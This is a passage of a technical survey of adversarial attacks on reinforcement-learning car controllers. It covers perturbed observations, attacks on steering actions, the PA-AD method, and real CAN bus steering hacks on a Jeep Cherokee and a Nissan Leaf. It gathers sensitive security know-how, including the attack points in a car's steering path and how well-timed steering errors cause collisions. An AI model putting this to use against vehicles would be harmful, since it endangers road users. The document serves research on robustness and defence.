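| Situation | Reward lost, random pattern | Reward lost, calculated pattern | Change in actions, random | Change in actions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | 17.7% | 0.064 | 0.126 |
| Left turn | 0% | 32.3% | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| Right turn | 10.7% | 32.2% | 0.046 | 0.062 |

The attack reduced the driver's reward almost twice as much in turns as on the straight. In the right turn, the calculated pattern changed the driver's actions only about a third more than a random pattern did, but it reduced the reward three times as much. Pushing the car consistently the wrong way seems to have mattered more than the total size of the change. Random patterns also reduced the reward there, so any odd object would have caused part of the loss.

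It is doubtful that this would work on a road. The driving policy saw the track from directly above, unlike a car's own cameras, and the perturbation budget was 0.9 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, so the pattern could be almost anything. Buddareddygari and colleagues also needed full knowledge of the policy. On the straight, where they tried moving the rectangle, the attack weakened as the rectangle moved away from the track and partly out of view.

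*PHANTOM* (2025) proposes street art painted in distorted perspective to deceive camera-based perception. These pictures look solid only from the right direction, so the camera on a car approaching round a bend might capture the intended view only briefly.

### Hostile vehicles

An attacker can also put the pattern on another vehicle. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern whose appearance changes as the two vehicles move relative to each other. In one example, the victim car's perception software misplaced the other vehicle by 31 centimetres, then 63, then 91. The other vehicle seemed to be moving into the victim's path, and the victim braked hard. The attack targets camera perception and the tracking of other vehicles, not an RL policy. It doesn't falsify d or θ, but a controller that swerved instead of braking could still steer the car off-centre.

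Connected cars can also receive false warnings by radio. An abstract in USENIX's programme describes how a compromised vehicle with valid credentials can falsely report emergency braking, causing the cars behind it to brake. That work tests a detector in simulation and doesn't involve an RL driver.

The simplest way to attack with another vehicle is to drive it badly. This needs no paint or radio, and every reading the victim receives is true. For example, a car on the inside of a bend can crowd its neighbour, forcing it outwards into an off-centre turn. A learned policy may have specific weaknesses that such a driver could exploit. Buddareddygari and colleagues point to earlier work by Gleave and others, who trained one agent to exploit the weaknesses of RL-trained agents in the same environment. But a human driver or a conventional controller would also struggle against someone determined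 to push them off the road.

### RL drivers and real vehicles rarely meet in one test

| Work | RL-trained target? | Physical test? | Vehicle's motion measured? | Effect on d or θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, 60 km/h | No, a human drove | Yes | No, only detection | None |
| Sato and colleagues, Autoware | No | Yes, up to 15 km/h | Yes | None |
| Nagata and colleagues | No | Yes | No, only estimated position | Could falsify both |
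| Tanaka and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in simulation | Could falsify both |
| Han and Kim, in USENIX's programme | No | Yes | Yes, for drones | Could falsify θ in a car |
| Boloor and colleagues | One of two drivers | No | Yes, in simulation | Network misjudges the road |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation | Network misjudges the road |

The attacks on RL drivers all took place in simulators, and none of the physical attacks targeted an RL driver. The physical LiDAR attacks may carry over to RL drivers, since any controller that loses the same points has the same problem. Attacks that use painted lines or patterned objects are less likely to carry over, because they depend on how a particular network responds to an image, and a pattern that works on one network may have no effect on another.

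### Traffic signs and production cars

Tests on production cars suggest that this happens often, at least with road signs. Attacks had looked promising in 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign reader in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tried three published methods of hiding signs on four recent production cars. They prepared each attack on two publicly available networks and used stop signs and speed limit signs, for 30 combinations in all.

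Twenty-eight of the 30 failed every time. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign reader. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the three methods had fooled a production car in its developers' test, but it failed on all four cars here. Some of the attacks that failed every time could still have a modest success rate, because each was run only three times. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

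Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had detected for one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability $p$, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear are

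$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the car checks for a sign at ten independent moments, an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time has a 35% chance of hiding it at all ten. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of the attacks worked on a car that had it, and none worked on the one car without it. The simpler reason is probably that patterns designed for public networks mostly don't work on the different networks inside these cars.

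We can learn little about steering from these tests, because the cars drove at 8 km/h in a rooftop car park and Wang and colleagues recorded whether the sign appeared on the display, not how the car moved. The systems that read the signs weren't RL controllers either. Memory would also help less against painted lines, because a stop sign stays where it is, while d and θ change constantly and the car has to keep measuring them. But the failure of patterns to carry over from one network to another would probably protect a car against lines and roadside objects, as long as the attacker can't get hold of its software to practise on.

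Newer kinds of driving controller may lose some of that protection. The Decoder reports that Luis Burbano and colleagues misled a robot vehicle with printed signs in more than 87% of physical tests. The vehicle's model could read, and a "PROCEED ONWARD" sign led it to continue despite an obstacle it had recognised. The attack relies on the meaning of the words rather than on an RL policy's response to a calculated pattern, so it may work on any model that can read them.

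## Altered actions as a test of how fragile a controller is

False readings and painted lines can make an RL-driven car crash only by making its policy choose a bad action. Researchers can also change the action directly, without deceiving the policy. He and colleagues did this mainly to test how fragile a controller is, but Wu, Lou and colleagues take the threat more seriously. Their 2025 paper, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, calls the compromise of a car's actuators a critical danger.

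Altering a controller's actions is a useful test even if no attacker could do it, because ordinary faults have similar effects. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, point out that a vehicle's grip, tyre pressure and weight change over time. A car on worn tyres turns less than its policy expects, much as if someone had reduced the steering command. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, use altered actions to represent the differences between a simulator and the real world. Altered actions cannot reproduce every disturbance, since no steering angle has the same effect as a bump that throws the car sideways.

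Actions are also simpler to search than observations, because a steering command is one number and a camera image contains thousands. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) note that the damage from a false observation depends on both the policy's network and the environment. If we know how the actions changed, the damage depends only on the environment.

### Three kinds of action adversary

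Tessler and colleagues define two decision processes in which an adversary interferes with the policy's actions. In the probabilistic action-robust process, the adversary takes over completely, but only some of the time. If $\pi$ is the policy, $\bar\pi$ is the adversary and α is the probability of a takeover, the car follows

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

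In the noisy action-robust process, the adversary interferes at every step, but only partly. The car carries out a weighted average of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

$$a' = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use an additive version. The adversary adds an error δ of limited size to the action:

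$$a' = a + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \rho$$

Here ρ is the perturbation budget for actions, to keep it separate from the budget ε for readings.

The table shows what happens to three steering commands when the adversary tries to steer fully right (−1) and both α and ρ are 0.1.

| Policy's command | Occasional takeover | Constant mixing | Additive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 in 10% of steps, otherwise 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
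| 0 | −1 in 10% of steps, otherwise 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.9 | −1 in 10% of steps, otherwise −0.9 | −0.91 | −1 |

Occasional takeover and constant mixing have the same average effect, but they represent different problems. Tessler and colleagues compare takeover to a sudden push and mixing to a constant force. With 50 steps a second and α = 0.1, the adversary takes over about five times a second, but the chance that it controls a given run of ten steps is one in ten billion. A lasting steering fault is therefore much more like mixing or an additive error than like takeover.

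Constant mixing also weakens the policy's own command, so it reduces hard corrections the most. If the policy steers fully left to move away from the right-hand edge, mixing reduces the command from 1 to 0.8, while the additive error reduces it to 0.9.

The best defence also differs between occasional takeovers and constant mixing. Tessler and colleagues prove that with occasional takeovers, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. With constant mixing, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because an adversary who can predict an action can prepare the most harmful offset for it.

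### Greedy and look-ahead attacks

An attacker with a limited budget has to decide when to use it. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared two ways of deciding. Their greedy attack has a budget $b$ for each step and uses it to make the current action as bad as possible, without planning later changes. Their look-ahead attack has a total budget $B$ for the next $H$ steps and plans them together:

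$$\min_{\|(\delta_t, \ldots, \delta_{t+H})\| \le B} \ \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

In words, it looks for the set of changes within the budget that most reduces the rewards from now on.

The attacker runs a copy of the policy in a copy of the environment and calculates a harmful change to the action at each future step. It then scales the changes down to fit the total budget, so steps with larger calculated changes get more of it. It applies only the first change, subtracts the amount used from the budget and repeats the process.

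Lee and colleagues tested both attacks on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, with ten landings for each setting. With a total budget of 3 over five steps, which the greedy attack spread evenly at 0.6 per step, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward. With a total of 5, the greedy attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack a severe one. At still larger budgets, both attacks did about as much damage as they could, so planning ahead helped less.

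A simple calculation shows why timing would matter for a car. If a car with a 3-metre wheelbase is travelling straight at 50 km/h and nothing corrects its course, a steering error of one degree for two seconds moves it sideways by 2.2 metres. An error of two degrees for the first second and none for the next moves it by 3.4 metres, because the car keeps the heading it gained in the first second. But a policy that steers back would have a second to recover from the early error, so the best timing for an attacker depends on the policy as well as the car.

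The look-ahead attack needs access to the policy's internals and a simulator that matches the victim's surroundings. Lee and colleagues kept their simulator matched by replaying every past action each time they planned, which they admit may be slow. On a real road, the attacker would also have to predict the traffic.

Engineers can use the same attack to find which controls matter most. In most of the landings Lee and colleagues examined, the attack changed the up-down command more than the left-right one. In one case the spacecraft touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, which wasted fuel and so lowered the reward without a crash.

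### What an action test implies about false readings

An action test can sometimes rule out successful attacks on the sensors. In the model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues use, the car's next state depends on its true current state and the action taken, so a false sensor reading can do harm only by changing the action.

Suppose an attacker can change each reading by up to ε. In state $s$, the attacker can make the policy choose any action in the set

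$$A_\varepsilon(s) = \{\pi(s+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The set $A_\varepsilon(s)$ contains the actions that the policy would choose for some nearby observation. A second attacker who controls the action directly, within a range that includes all of $A_\varepsilon(s)$, can copy any attack on the readings by substituting the action that the false reading would cause. The car then moves in exactly the same way. The second attacker can also choose any other action in the range, so its best attack must do at least as much harm. This holds whether we measure harm by lost reward, collisions or distance from the lane, provided that both attackers can act at the same moments and have the same information.

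To apply this, we need to know how wide the range of actions has to be. If the policy's action never changes by more than $L$ per unit of change in the readings, then

$$|\pi(s+\delta) - \pi(s)| \le L\varepsilon$$

and an additive budget of ρ = Lε is enough.

The toy driver from earlier steers by $u = -(\theta + 0.5\,d)$. If both readings change by one unit in the same direction, the command changes by 1.5, so $L$ is 1.5. Reading errors of up to 0.1 therefore match an action budget of 0.15. In the earlier example, where θ = −0.15 and d = −0.25, the correct command is 0.275, and either false readings or an additive error within these limits can produce any command from 0.125 to 0.425. If either attacker pushes constantly in one direction on a straight road, the car settles 0.3 of the way from the centre line to the edge, which is 1.5 metres on a 10-metre track.

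For this driver the two attacks are equally strong, because every command in the range can be produced by some false reading. With most policies, the action attacker has more options. $L$ describes the policy at its most sensitive, and the policy may react much less in many states. If a reading error of 0.1 can move the steering by only 0.02 in a particular bend, an action test with a budget of 0.15 is far harsher than any attack on the readings. If a policy with several outputs has learned to brake whenever it steers hard, there may be no false reading that makes it steer hard at full throttle, but an action attacker can combine the two.

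A policy that survives every action attack within the matching range will therefore also survive every attack on the readings within ε, but a policy that fails the action test may still be safe from false readings. The 2024 driver crashed in about 60% and 78% of runs with altered steering but almost never with false readings. These runs show that a limited change to the steering can cause a crash, but they don't show that any false reading could cause that change.

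The condition "every action attack" is hard to meet. With the smallest budget, the greedy attack failed against the policy controlling Lee and colleagues' spacecraft, but the look-ahead attack defeated it. Someone who had tried only the greedy attack would have concluded that the policy was safe. An action test can rule out attacks on the readings only if it includes the worst attack in the range, or one close to it.

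The test also becomes useless if $L$ is too large. For Edwards's hand-written TORCS driver, $L$ is about 3.3, so reading errors of 0.3 require an action budget of almost 1. That is close to full lock, which would crash almost any car at speed. Neural networks can have a much larger $L$, which simple calculations often overestimate. Engineers can reduce the problem by calculating the range separately for each state or building a limit on $L$ into the network, an approach included in Schott and colleagues' survey.

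The adversaries that Tessler and colleagues define can't always reproduce the effect of a false reading, even with a suitable α. For a command of 0.9, mixing with α = 0.15 can produce only values from 0.615 to 0.915. If a false reading pushed the command to 1, mixing couldn't reproduce that change, but an additive budget of 0.15 could.

### Policies that choose from a fixed list

A driver with five steering values has no finite $L$, because an arbitrarily small change in the readings can switch the steering from 0.1 to 0.5.

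The argument still works if we list the actions instead of calculating a range. In each state, the tester finds every steering value that the driver would choose for some reading within ε, and lets the adversary pick any of them. For the car in the example above, rounding the commands to the five values gives these lists:

| Largest reading error | Commands before rounding | Steering values the adversary may use |
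|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 to 0.425 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.175 to 0.725 | −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5 |

With the smaller error, the adversary can only leave the correction unchanged or strengthen it, but with the larger error it can steer the car outwards by moving the choice two places along the list, from 0.1 to −0.1.

He and colleagues moved the steering by only one place. For the rounded toy driver, a free choice between neighbouring values covers reading errors of 0.1 whenever either of their triggers is active, but not errors of 0.3. Even if their driver had survived the steering attack, an attack with the larger reading error might still have succeeded.

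A policy that chooses actions at random from a list can have a finite $L$, measured in probabilities, if those probabilities change smoothly as the readings change. Occasional takeovers can't reproduce every effect of a false reading on such a policy, because they leave every action with at least 1 − α of its original probability. A false reading might reduce a 5% chance of braking to zero, while an adversary that takes over 10% of the time can reduce it only to 4.5%.

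### Policies with memory

The argument so far assumes that the policy uses only the current observation. If the policy also keeps information from earlier observations, a false reading can affect its actions long after the attack has stopped.

Suppose a policy adds 0.02 times the sum of all its past position readings to its steering. A single reading that is off by 0.1 changes the next command by only 0.002. But the policy keeps every error in its sum, so after fifty such readings, or one second, its commands are off by 0.1, and they stay off after the readings become accurate again. An action attacker whose budget is based on the change from a single reading, 0.002 per command, could not have the same effect.

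To restore the guarantee, the tester has to let the adversary choose any action that some false history could produce, and keep choosing after the false readings end. The adversary needs three extra steps if the policy uses only the last four camera images. A recurrent network can carry information forward indefinitely, so the range of allowed actions may become too wide to be useful.

Memory can also protect a policy. Schott and colleagues report that recurrent networks limit the effect of a single false observation, because each decision draws on a whole sequence of observations. Memory may even be necessary when an attacker can falsify the readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that in this case there may be no best policy that follows one fixed rule based on the current observation. Such a policy always exists under Tessler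 and colleagues' occasional takeovers, because the controller still receives the true state.

### From a harmful action to a false reading

Sun and colleagues treat every attack on a trained policy as a way of replacing it with a worse one. Their method, PA-AD, builds a stronger attack on observations by first deciding how the policy's behaviour should change and then searching for a false observation that causes the change.

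PA-AD divides the work between two parts. The "director" is trained by RL and is rewarded when the victim loses reward. At each step it receives the true state and picks a change in the victim's behaviour. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director simply names the action $\hat a$ that it wants. The "actor" then uses the victim's internals to search for the observation within the budget that favours that action most:

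$$\tilde s = \arg\max_{\|s'-s\| \le \varepsilon} \Big[ \pi(\hat a \mid s') - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid s') \Big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s')$ is the network's output for each action. If the victim outputs a continuous steering angle, the actor instead searches for the observation that brings that angle closest to the director's target.

The director can plan ahead, so it may choose a harmless-looking action now that leads the victim into a harmful situation later. It also has far fewer options than an attacker that learns to alter images directly. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while each observation is an image with thousands of pixels.

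Sun and colleagues prove that this division doesn't exclude the strongest attack. If an attacker gradually shifts the victim's action probabilities in one state and leaves those in all other states unchanged, the victim's expected return either rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. At least one end of the shift is therefore as good for the attacker as any point in between. This means the actor can always push as far as the budget allows, and the director needs to learn only the direction. The proof assumes that the director and actor do their jobs perfectly, which trained networks may not.

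The table compares PA-AD with random errors and with an attacker that learns the false observations directly. Pong and RoadRunner are video games with image observations, and HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated walking robots.

| Task | Error limit | Reward without attack | Random errors | Directly learned attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
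| HalfCheetah, 17 readings | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 111 readings | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD had its clearest advantage with images, where the directly learned attack barely worked after the same amount of training. On HalfCheetah, which has only 17 readings, the direct attack did slightly more damage than PA-AD. A driver that receives θ, d and a few other numbers might therefore be just as vulnerable to the direct attack as to PA-AD, while PA-AD would matter more for a driver that uses a camera.

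In Pong, the error limit was about a twentieth of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. Cameras and ordinary image files that store whole brightness levels can't capture such a small change. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software after it had converted the image to decimals. The result is therefore much better evidence of how sensitive the network was than of what someone could do to a camera from the roadside.

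Sun and colleagues also attacked a recurrent policy that its developers had trained to resist false observations. Despite the policy's memory of earlier observations, its reward in the Ant task fell from 5,359 to 3,765 under the directly learned attack and to 220 under PA-AD.

None of these tasks involved driving, but the attacker in *Less is More* also chose an action first and then looked for a false observation to induce it. Replacing the action directly caused only slightly more collisions than using false observations, which suggests that false observations could produce nearly all the actions needed to cause a crash.

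### Comparisons on the same driver or the same attack

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues attacked a TORCS driver through its camera images, its choice of action and the road. The driver was a deep Q-network with nine actions, which combined steering left, right or straight with accelerating, braking or neither. Without an attack it earned an average reward of about 1,721 per run.

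The attack on the choice of action used a second network, trained to add errors to the driver's nine scores so that a worse action could score highest. This reduced the driver's reward, and reduced it more when larger errors were allowed. The image attacks described earlier also worked.

These results don't establish which attack is stronger. Xiao and colleagues limited the image attacks to changes of 0.05 or 0.1 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and limited the action attack by the size of the errors in the scores, with no reason to think the two limits are equivalent. Xiao and colleagues also give the action attack's results only as a graph. A matched test would have found which of the nine actions the permitted image changes could cause, and limited the action attacker to those.

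Xiao and colleagues changed ten numbers describing the road's friction and bumps, each by up to 10%, to try to make the car end up in a chosen bad position. A search trained by RL left the car 22.75 units from the target on average, only 9% closer than random changes did (25.02). With a simulated hopping robot, the same method almost exactly reached its target, cutting the distance from 1.89 to 0.0017. Xiao and colleagues still consider changes to the environment a more realistic risk than false observations or altered actions, because the attacker needs no access to the car's software.

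*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, compares the effect of the same kind of steering attack on two drivers. One was an end-to-end policy trained by RL, and the other was the modular driver supplied with the CARLA simulator, which plans a path and follows it with a conventional feedback controller. Each had to overtake six slower vehicles on a motorway within 18 seconds. Without an attack, neither collided with anything.

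The attacker, itself trained by RL, added limited errors to the steering to try to cause a side collision during overtaking. It couldn't change the throttle or brakes, so the driver could still slow down. An attacker that received camera images of the traffic did better than one that received only data on the car's motion.

The modular driver stayed closer to its planned path under attack than the RL policy did. Wu and colleagues credit its feedback controller, which quickly corrects any departure from the path. They suggest that the RL policy steered less precisely because it had learned to balance following the path against speed and safety. If so, some of the damage came from what the policy had learned, not just from the physics of a car with faulty steering.

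The two drivers also had different inputs, since the modular driver planned its path from map data while the RL policy worked from images. A conventional controller limited to the same images might have lost some of its advantage. The result comes from one policy on one stretch of simulated motorway. An RL policy rewarded mainly for following its path closely might have resisted the attack better.

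## Altered steering commands in real vehicles

In 2024, He and colleagues called altered steering a theoretical attack. In one sense that was already out of date, because researchers had used false commands to turn the steering wheel of a moving production car in 2016. Others did it again in 2025. But a person was driving each car, and the false commands simply jerked the wheel. Making limited, well-timed changes to a learned policy's steering is a different attack, and all published tests of it were in simulators.

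### From the driving computer to the wheels

In their 2023 paper, Wu and colleagues describe how a steering command reaches the wheels. The driving computer sends the steering value as a digital message over the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. A converter turns the value into an analog electrical signal, which a cable carries to the motor that turns the wheels. Wu and colleagues name the bus and the cable as points of attack. An attacker could also change the command before it leaves the computer, or tamper with the unit that receives it.

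| Point on the path | What the attacker does | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | Changes the policy's output | A foothold in the driving software |
| CAN bus | Sends false messages or replaces true ones | Control of a unit that can reach the steering, or a physical connection |
| Steering control unit | Changes how the unit treats its messages | A way to alter that unit's software |
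| Analog cable | Adds electrical interference | A transmitter close to the cable |

The 2024 experiment corresponds to the first row. The second row matters most for real cars, because nothing in an ordinary CAN message proves which unit sent it. An attacker who controls the entertainment system may therefore be able to send a message that the steering accepts. To prevent this, carmakers split the network into several buses, connected by a gateway that passes some messages and blocks others.

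Sending a false steering command is easier than altering a real one, but the steering unit then receives both commands and may detect that they disagree. An attacker who wants to add two degrees to whatever the policy chose has to intercept each command, read it and pass on a changed version in time. Interference on the analog cable adds to the signal without interception, but gives the attacker much less control over the result.

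### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015 and 2016

Researchers had been injecting CAN messages into cars since 2010, but critics objected that this required close physical access. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) answered that objection by remotely taking control of some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They entered through the entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

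The remote attack gave the hackers much more control over the Jeep's brakes than over its steering. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a journalist who was in the Jeep when the hackers disabled its brakes and it slid into a ditch. At that stage they could turn the wheel only when the car was in reverse, probably because they were using its parking assistant.

A year later they overcame that limit, but the attack was no longer remote. According to Threatpost, they needed physical access through the diagnostic port. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) says they used the parking system to jerk the steering wheel through 180 degrees while the car was moving. With a typical steering ratio of about 15 to 1, that turns the front wheels about 12 degrees, slightly more than the largest steering value available to the 2024 driver.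 Engadget judged the attack extremely difficult to carry out in the real world.

They also had to bypass the Jeep's checks. If certain values on the bus conflicted, the affected systems shut down, so sending a false steering message alongside the true one would only have caused a shutdown. That response is fairly safe when a person is driving, but in a car with no human driver, a steering shutdown is dangerous unless a backup takes over.

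### The Nissan Leaf in 2025

SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that researchers at the security company PCAutomotive entered a 2020 Leaf through the entertainment system's Bluetooth connection. They then set up a lasting link over the mobile network, which let them control the doors, horn, mirrors, wipers and steering wheel over the internet, even while the car was moving.

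*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov, 2025) lists poor filtering between the buses among the car's flaws. The gateway, which should have kept the entertainment system away from the steering, let through diagnostic messages, which workshops use to test parts. One of these made the driver-assistance unit move the wheel, so the researchers didn't have to imitate the car's ordinary steering messages. INCIBE's official record of another of the flaws, *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), rates it critical, with a severity of 9.3. That flaw let an attacker who already controlled the main entertainment processor send any message over the connected bus.

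*Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes the demonstration, in which one researcher worked from a laptop while two others rode in the car. He tracked the Leaf by satellite positioning, recorded the conversation inside and later jerked the steering wheel remotely. Neither Glon nor SecurityWeek gives the car's speed or how far the wheel turned, so it is hard to judge whether the car would have left its lane.

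Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the researchers couldn't control the throttle or brakes. TechSpot's headline, *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*, therefore overstates the result. But TechSpot considers the threat fairly low, partly because the attack works on only one model and partly because a remote attacker can't see the road. The second reason is weaker for a self-driving car, because an intruder might be able to use its cameras.

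PCAutomotive told Nissan about the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. When SecurityWeek asked about countermeasures in 2025, Nissan declined to describe any.

### Cases from 2026

Work published in 2026 adds evidence about how attackers can gain access to cars, but none of the cases below involved turning the wheels of a moving car. The closest is Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026), which describes seven flaws in CAN XL, a new version of the CAN standard that few production cars use yet. The flaws let an attacker who controls one computer on the network intercept and replace another computer's messages, take a computer offline, or send different information to different systems. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that imitates a car's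 network.

A limited change to the steering requires replacing messages, and several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN. The attacker still needs another way into the car first. The flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it has them, but the standard's designers can still correct them before it becomes common. The researchers proposed changes to the standard, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its own device.

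Researchers in Gothenburg argue that weaknesses have moved from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a case that fits this pattern, in which outsiders could open the doors and start the engines of every connected car from two manufacturers until the manufacturers patched the flaw. An attacker who takes over an owner's account can usually do only what the app allows the owner to do, which does not normally include steering at speed.

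### Full takeover and bounded interference

In a full takeover, the attacker replaces the policy's steering value, so nothing the policy has learned affects the steering. The policy may still control the brakes, as it would have in the Leaf, but a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 1.7 seconds to stop. If the attacker turns the wheels enough to accelerate the car sideways at 4 m/s², the car crosses a half-metre margin in half a second.

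When the interference is bounded, as with the additive errors described earlier, the policy still observes the road and "consistently resists the attack", as Wu and colleagues put it. The outcome depends on how strongly and how soon the policy steers back.

### Overtaking while someone interferes with the steering

Wu and colleagues tested bounded interference on the CARLA motorway task described in the previous section, in which the attacker tries to cause a side collision while the victim is overtaking. The victim's target speed was 16 m/s (about 58 km/h), and it had to pass six cars travelling at 22 km/h.

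In Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper, the driver chooses a steering adjustment $\Delta_t$ between −1 and 1 every tenth of a second, and the software blends it with the previous steering command. The attacker adds an error $\delta_t$ to the adjustment:

$$a_t = 0.1\,(\Delta_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 1, the attacker can change the steering by 10% of its full range in one step. Each command builds on the last, so the change grows if the attacker keeps pushing one way and the driver doesn't respond. After $k$ steps it is $\varepsilon(1 - 0.9^k)$, which reaches 41% of the range in half a second and 65% in a second.

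Even one step is a large change at this speed. The 2023 paper gives the maximum steering angle as 70 degrees, so if the same limit applies, 10% is 7 degrees. To follow that angle at 58 km/h, a car with a 3-metre wheelbase would need a sideways acceleration of about 10 m/s², which is more than its tyres can provide on a dry road.

The driver can cancel the attack completely with an opposite adjustment, which takes all of its available adjustment at ε = 1 and half at ε = 0.5. A driver that noticed the attack immediately and responded with full force should therefore be able to overcome any budget below 1. In practice, it has to notice the attack first, and an abrupt correction at speed carries its own risk.

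### A camera or a motion sensor

Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't read the driver's sensors, so they gave the attacker its own. One version used a camera on the roof, which shows nearby traffic but might attract attention. The other used a motion sensor inside the car that recorded the car's acceleration and rotation over the last 3.2 seconds. This sensor is easy to hide but can't detect other vehicles.

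The attacker received a reward for a side collision and a penalty for any other kind, such as hitting the barrier. It also lost reward for interfering when the victim was not roughly alongside another car, which taught it to wait. Wu and colleagues defined "alongside" as within 60 degrees of the other car's side-on direction. If the cars are 3.5 metres apart and one passes the other at 10 metres per second, the attacker has about 1.2 seconds to interfere without losing reward for bad timing.

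Training the motion-sensor version directly didn't work because the readings contain little information about where other cars are, so Wu and colleagues trained it to imitate the camera version. Once trained, it didn't need a camera. It presumably learned to recognise the movements of a car that is starting to overtake.

With ε = 1, the camera version of the attack reduced the end-to-end RL driver's average reward by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28, over 30 drives. Nearly all the side collisions happened at the first of the six slower cars. If a collision ended the drive, much of the 84% is reward the driver would have earned on the rest of the road, so the figure measures how early it crashed more than how badly it drove. The motion-sensor version was less consistent but still caused the intended collisions.

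The effect changed sharply between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75. To find the threshold, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested budgets from 0 to 1.2, with ten drives at each level. They measured the average size of the errors the attacker actually used.

| | Modular driver | End-to-end RL driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at which successful attacks became more common than failures | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
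| Average time to collision | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

Wu and colleagues compare these times with 1.25 seconds, the fastest human reaction time in complex real driving reported in work they cite. On average, both cars crashed before a person could have taken over. But the modular driver crashed only near the end of the 1.2-second window, so it might have avoided the crash by passing the other car slightly faster.

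The timing and direction of the steering errors mattered as well as their size. In the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues also tried adding random errors during a randomly chosen 2.5-second period, and adding them only during overtaking. The trained attacker did much better than either of these simpler attacks. Random errors partly cancel out, especially after the software blends each command with the previous one, while steady errors in one direction add up.

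### Does a modular driver resist better?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues concluded that the modular driver was more resilient than the RL driver, but in 2025, Wu and colleagues found that resilience depended on the size of the error. The modular driver coped well with small errors and followed its path more precisely than the end-to-end RL driver, but it became highly vulnerable to large errors, which the RL driver withstood better.

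The papers agree that the modular driver's feedback controller corrects small errors quickly. The 2023 conclusion relied heavily on this path-following advantage, along with the slightly higher collision threshold. The 2025 paper used path deviation as its main measure and considered strong attacks separately.

The reason the modular driver did worse under strong attacks is less clear. A controller tuned for precise path-following may respond badly once the car is far from its path, whereas the RL driver had been trained in a wider range of situations. Wu and colleagues also changed the test between the papers, allowing 25 seconds for the overtaking instead of 18, and may have retrained or retuned the drivers. Those changes could explain part of the difference.

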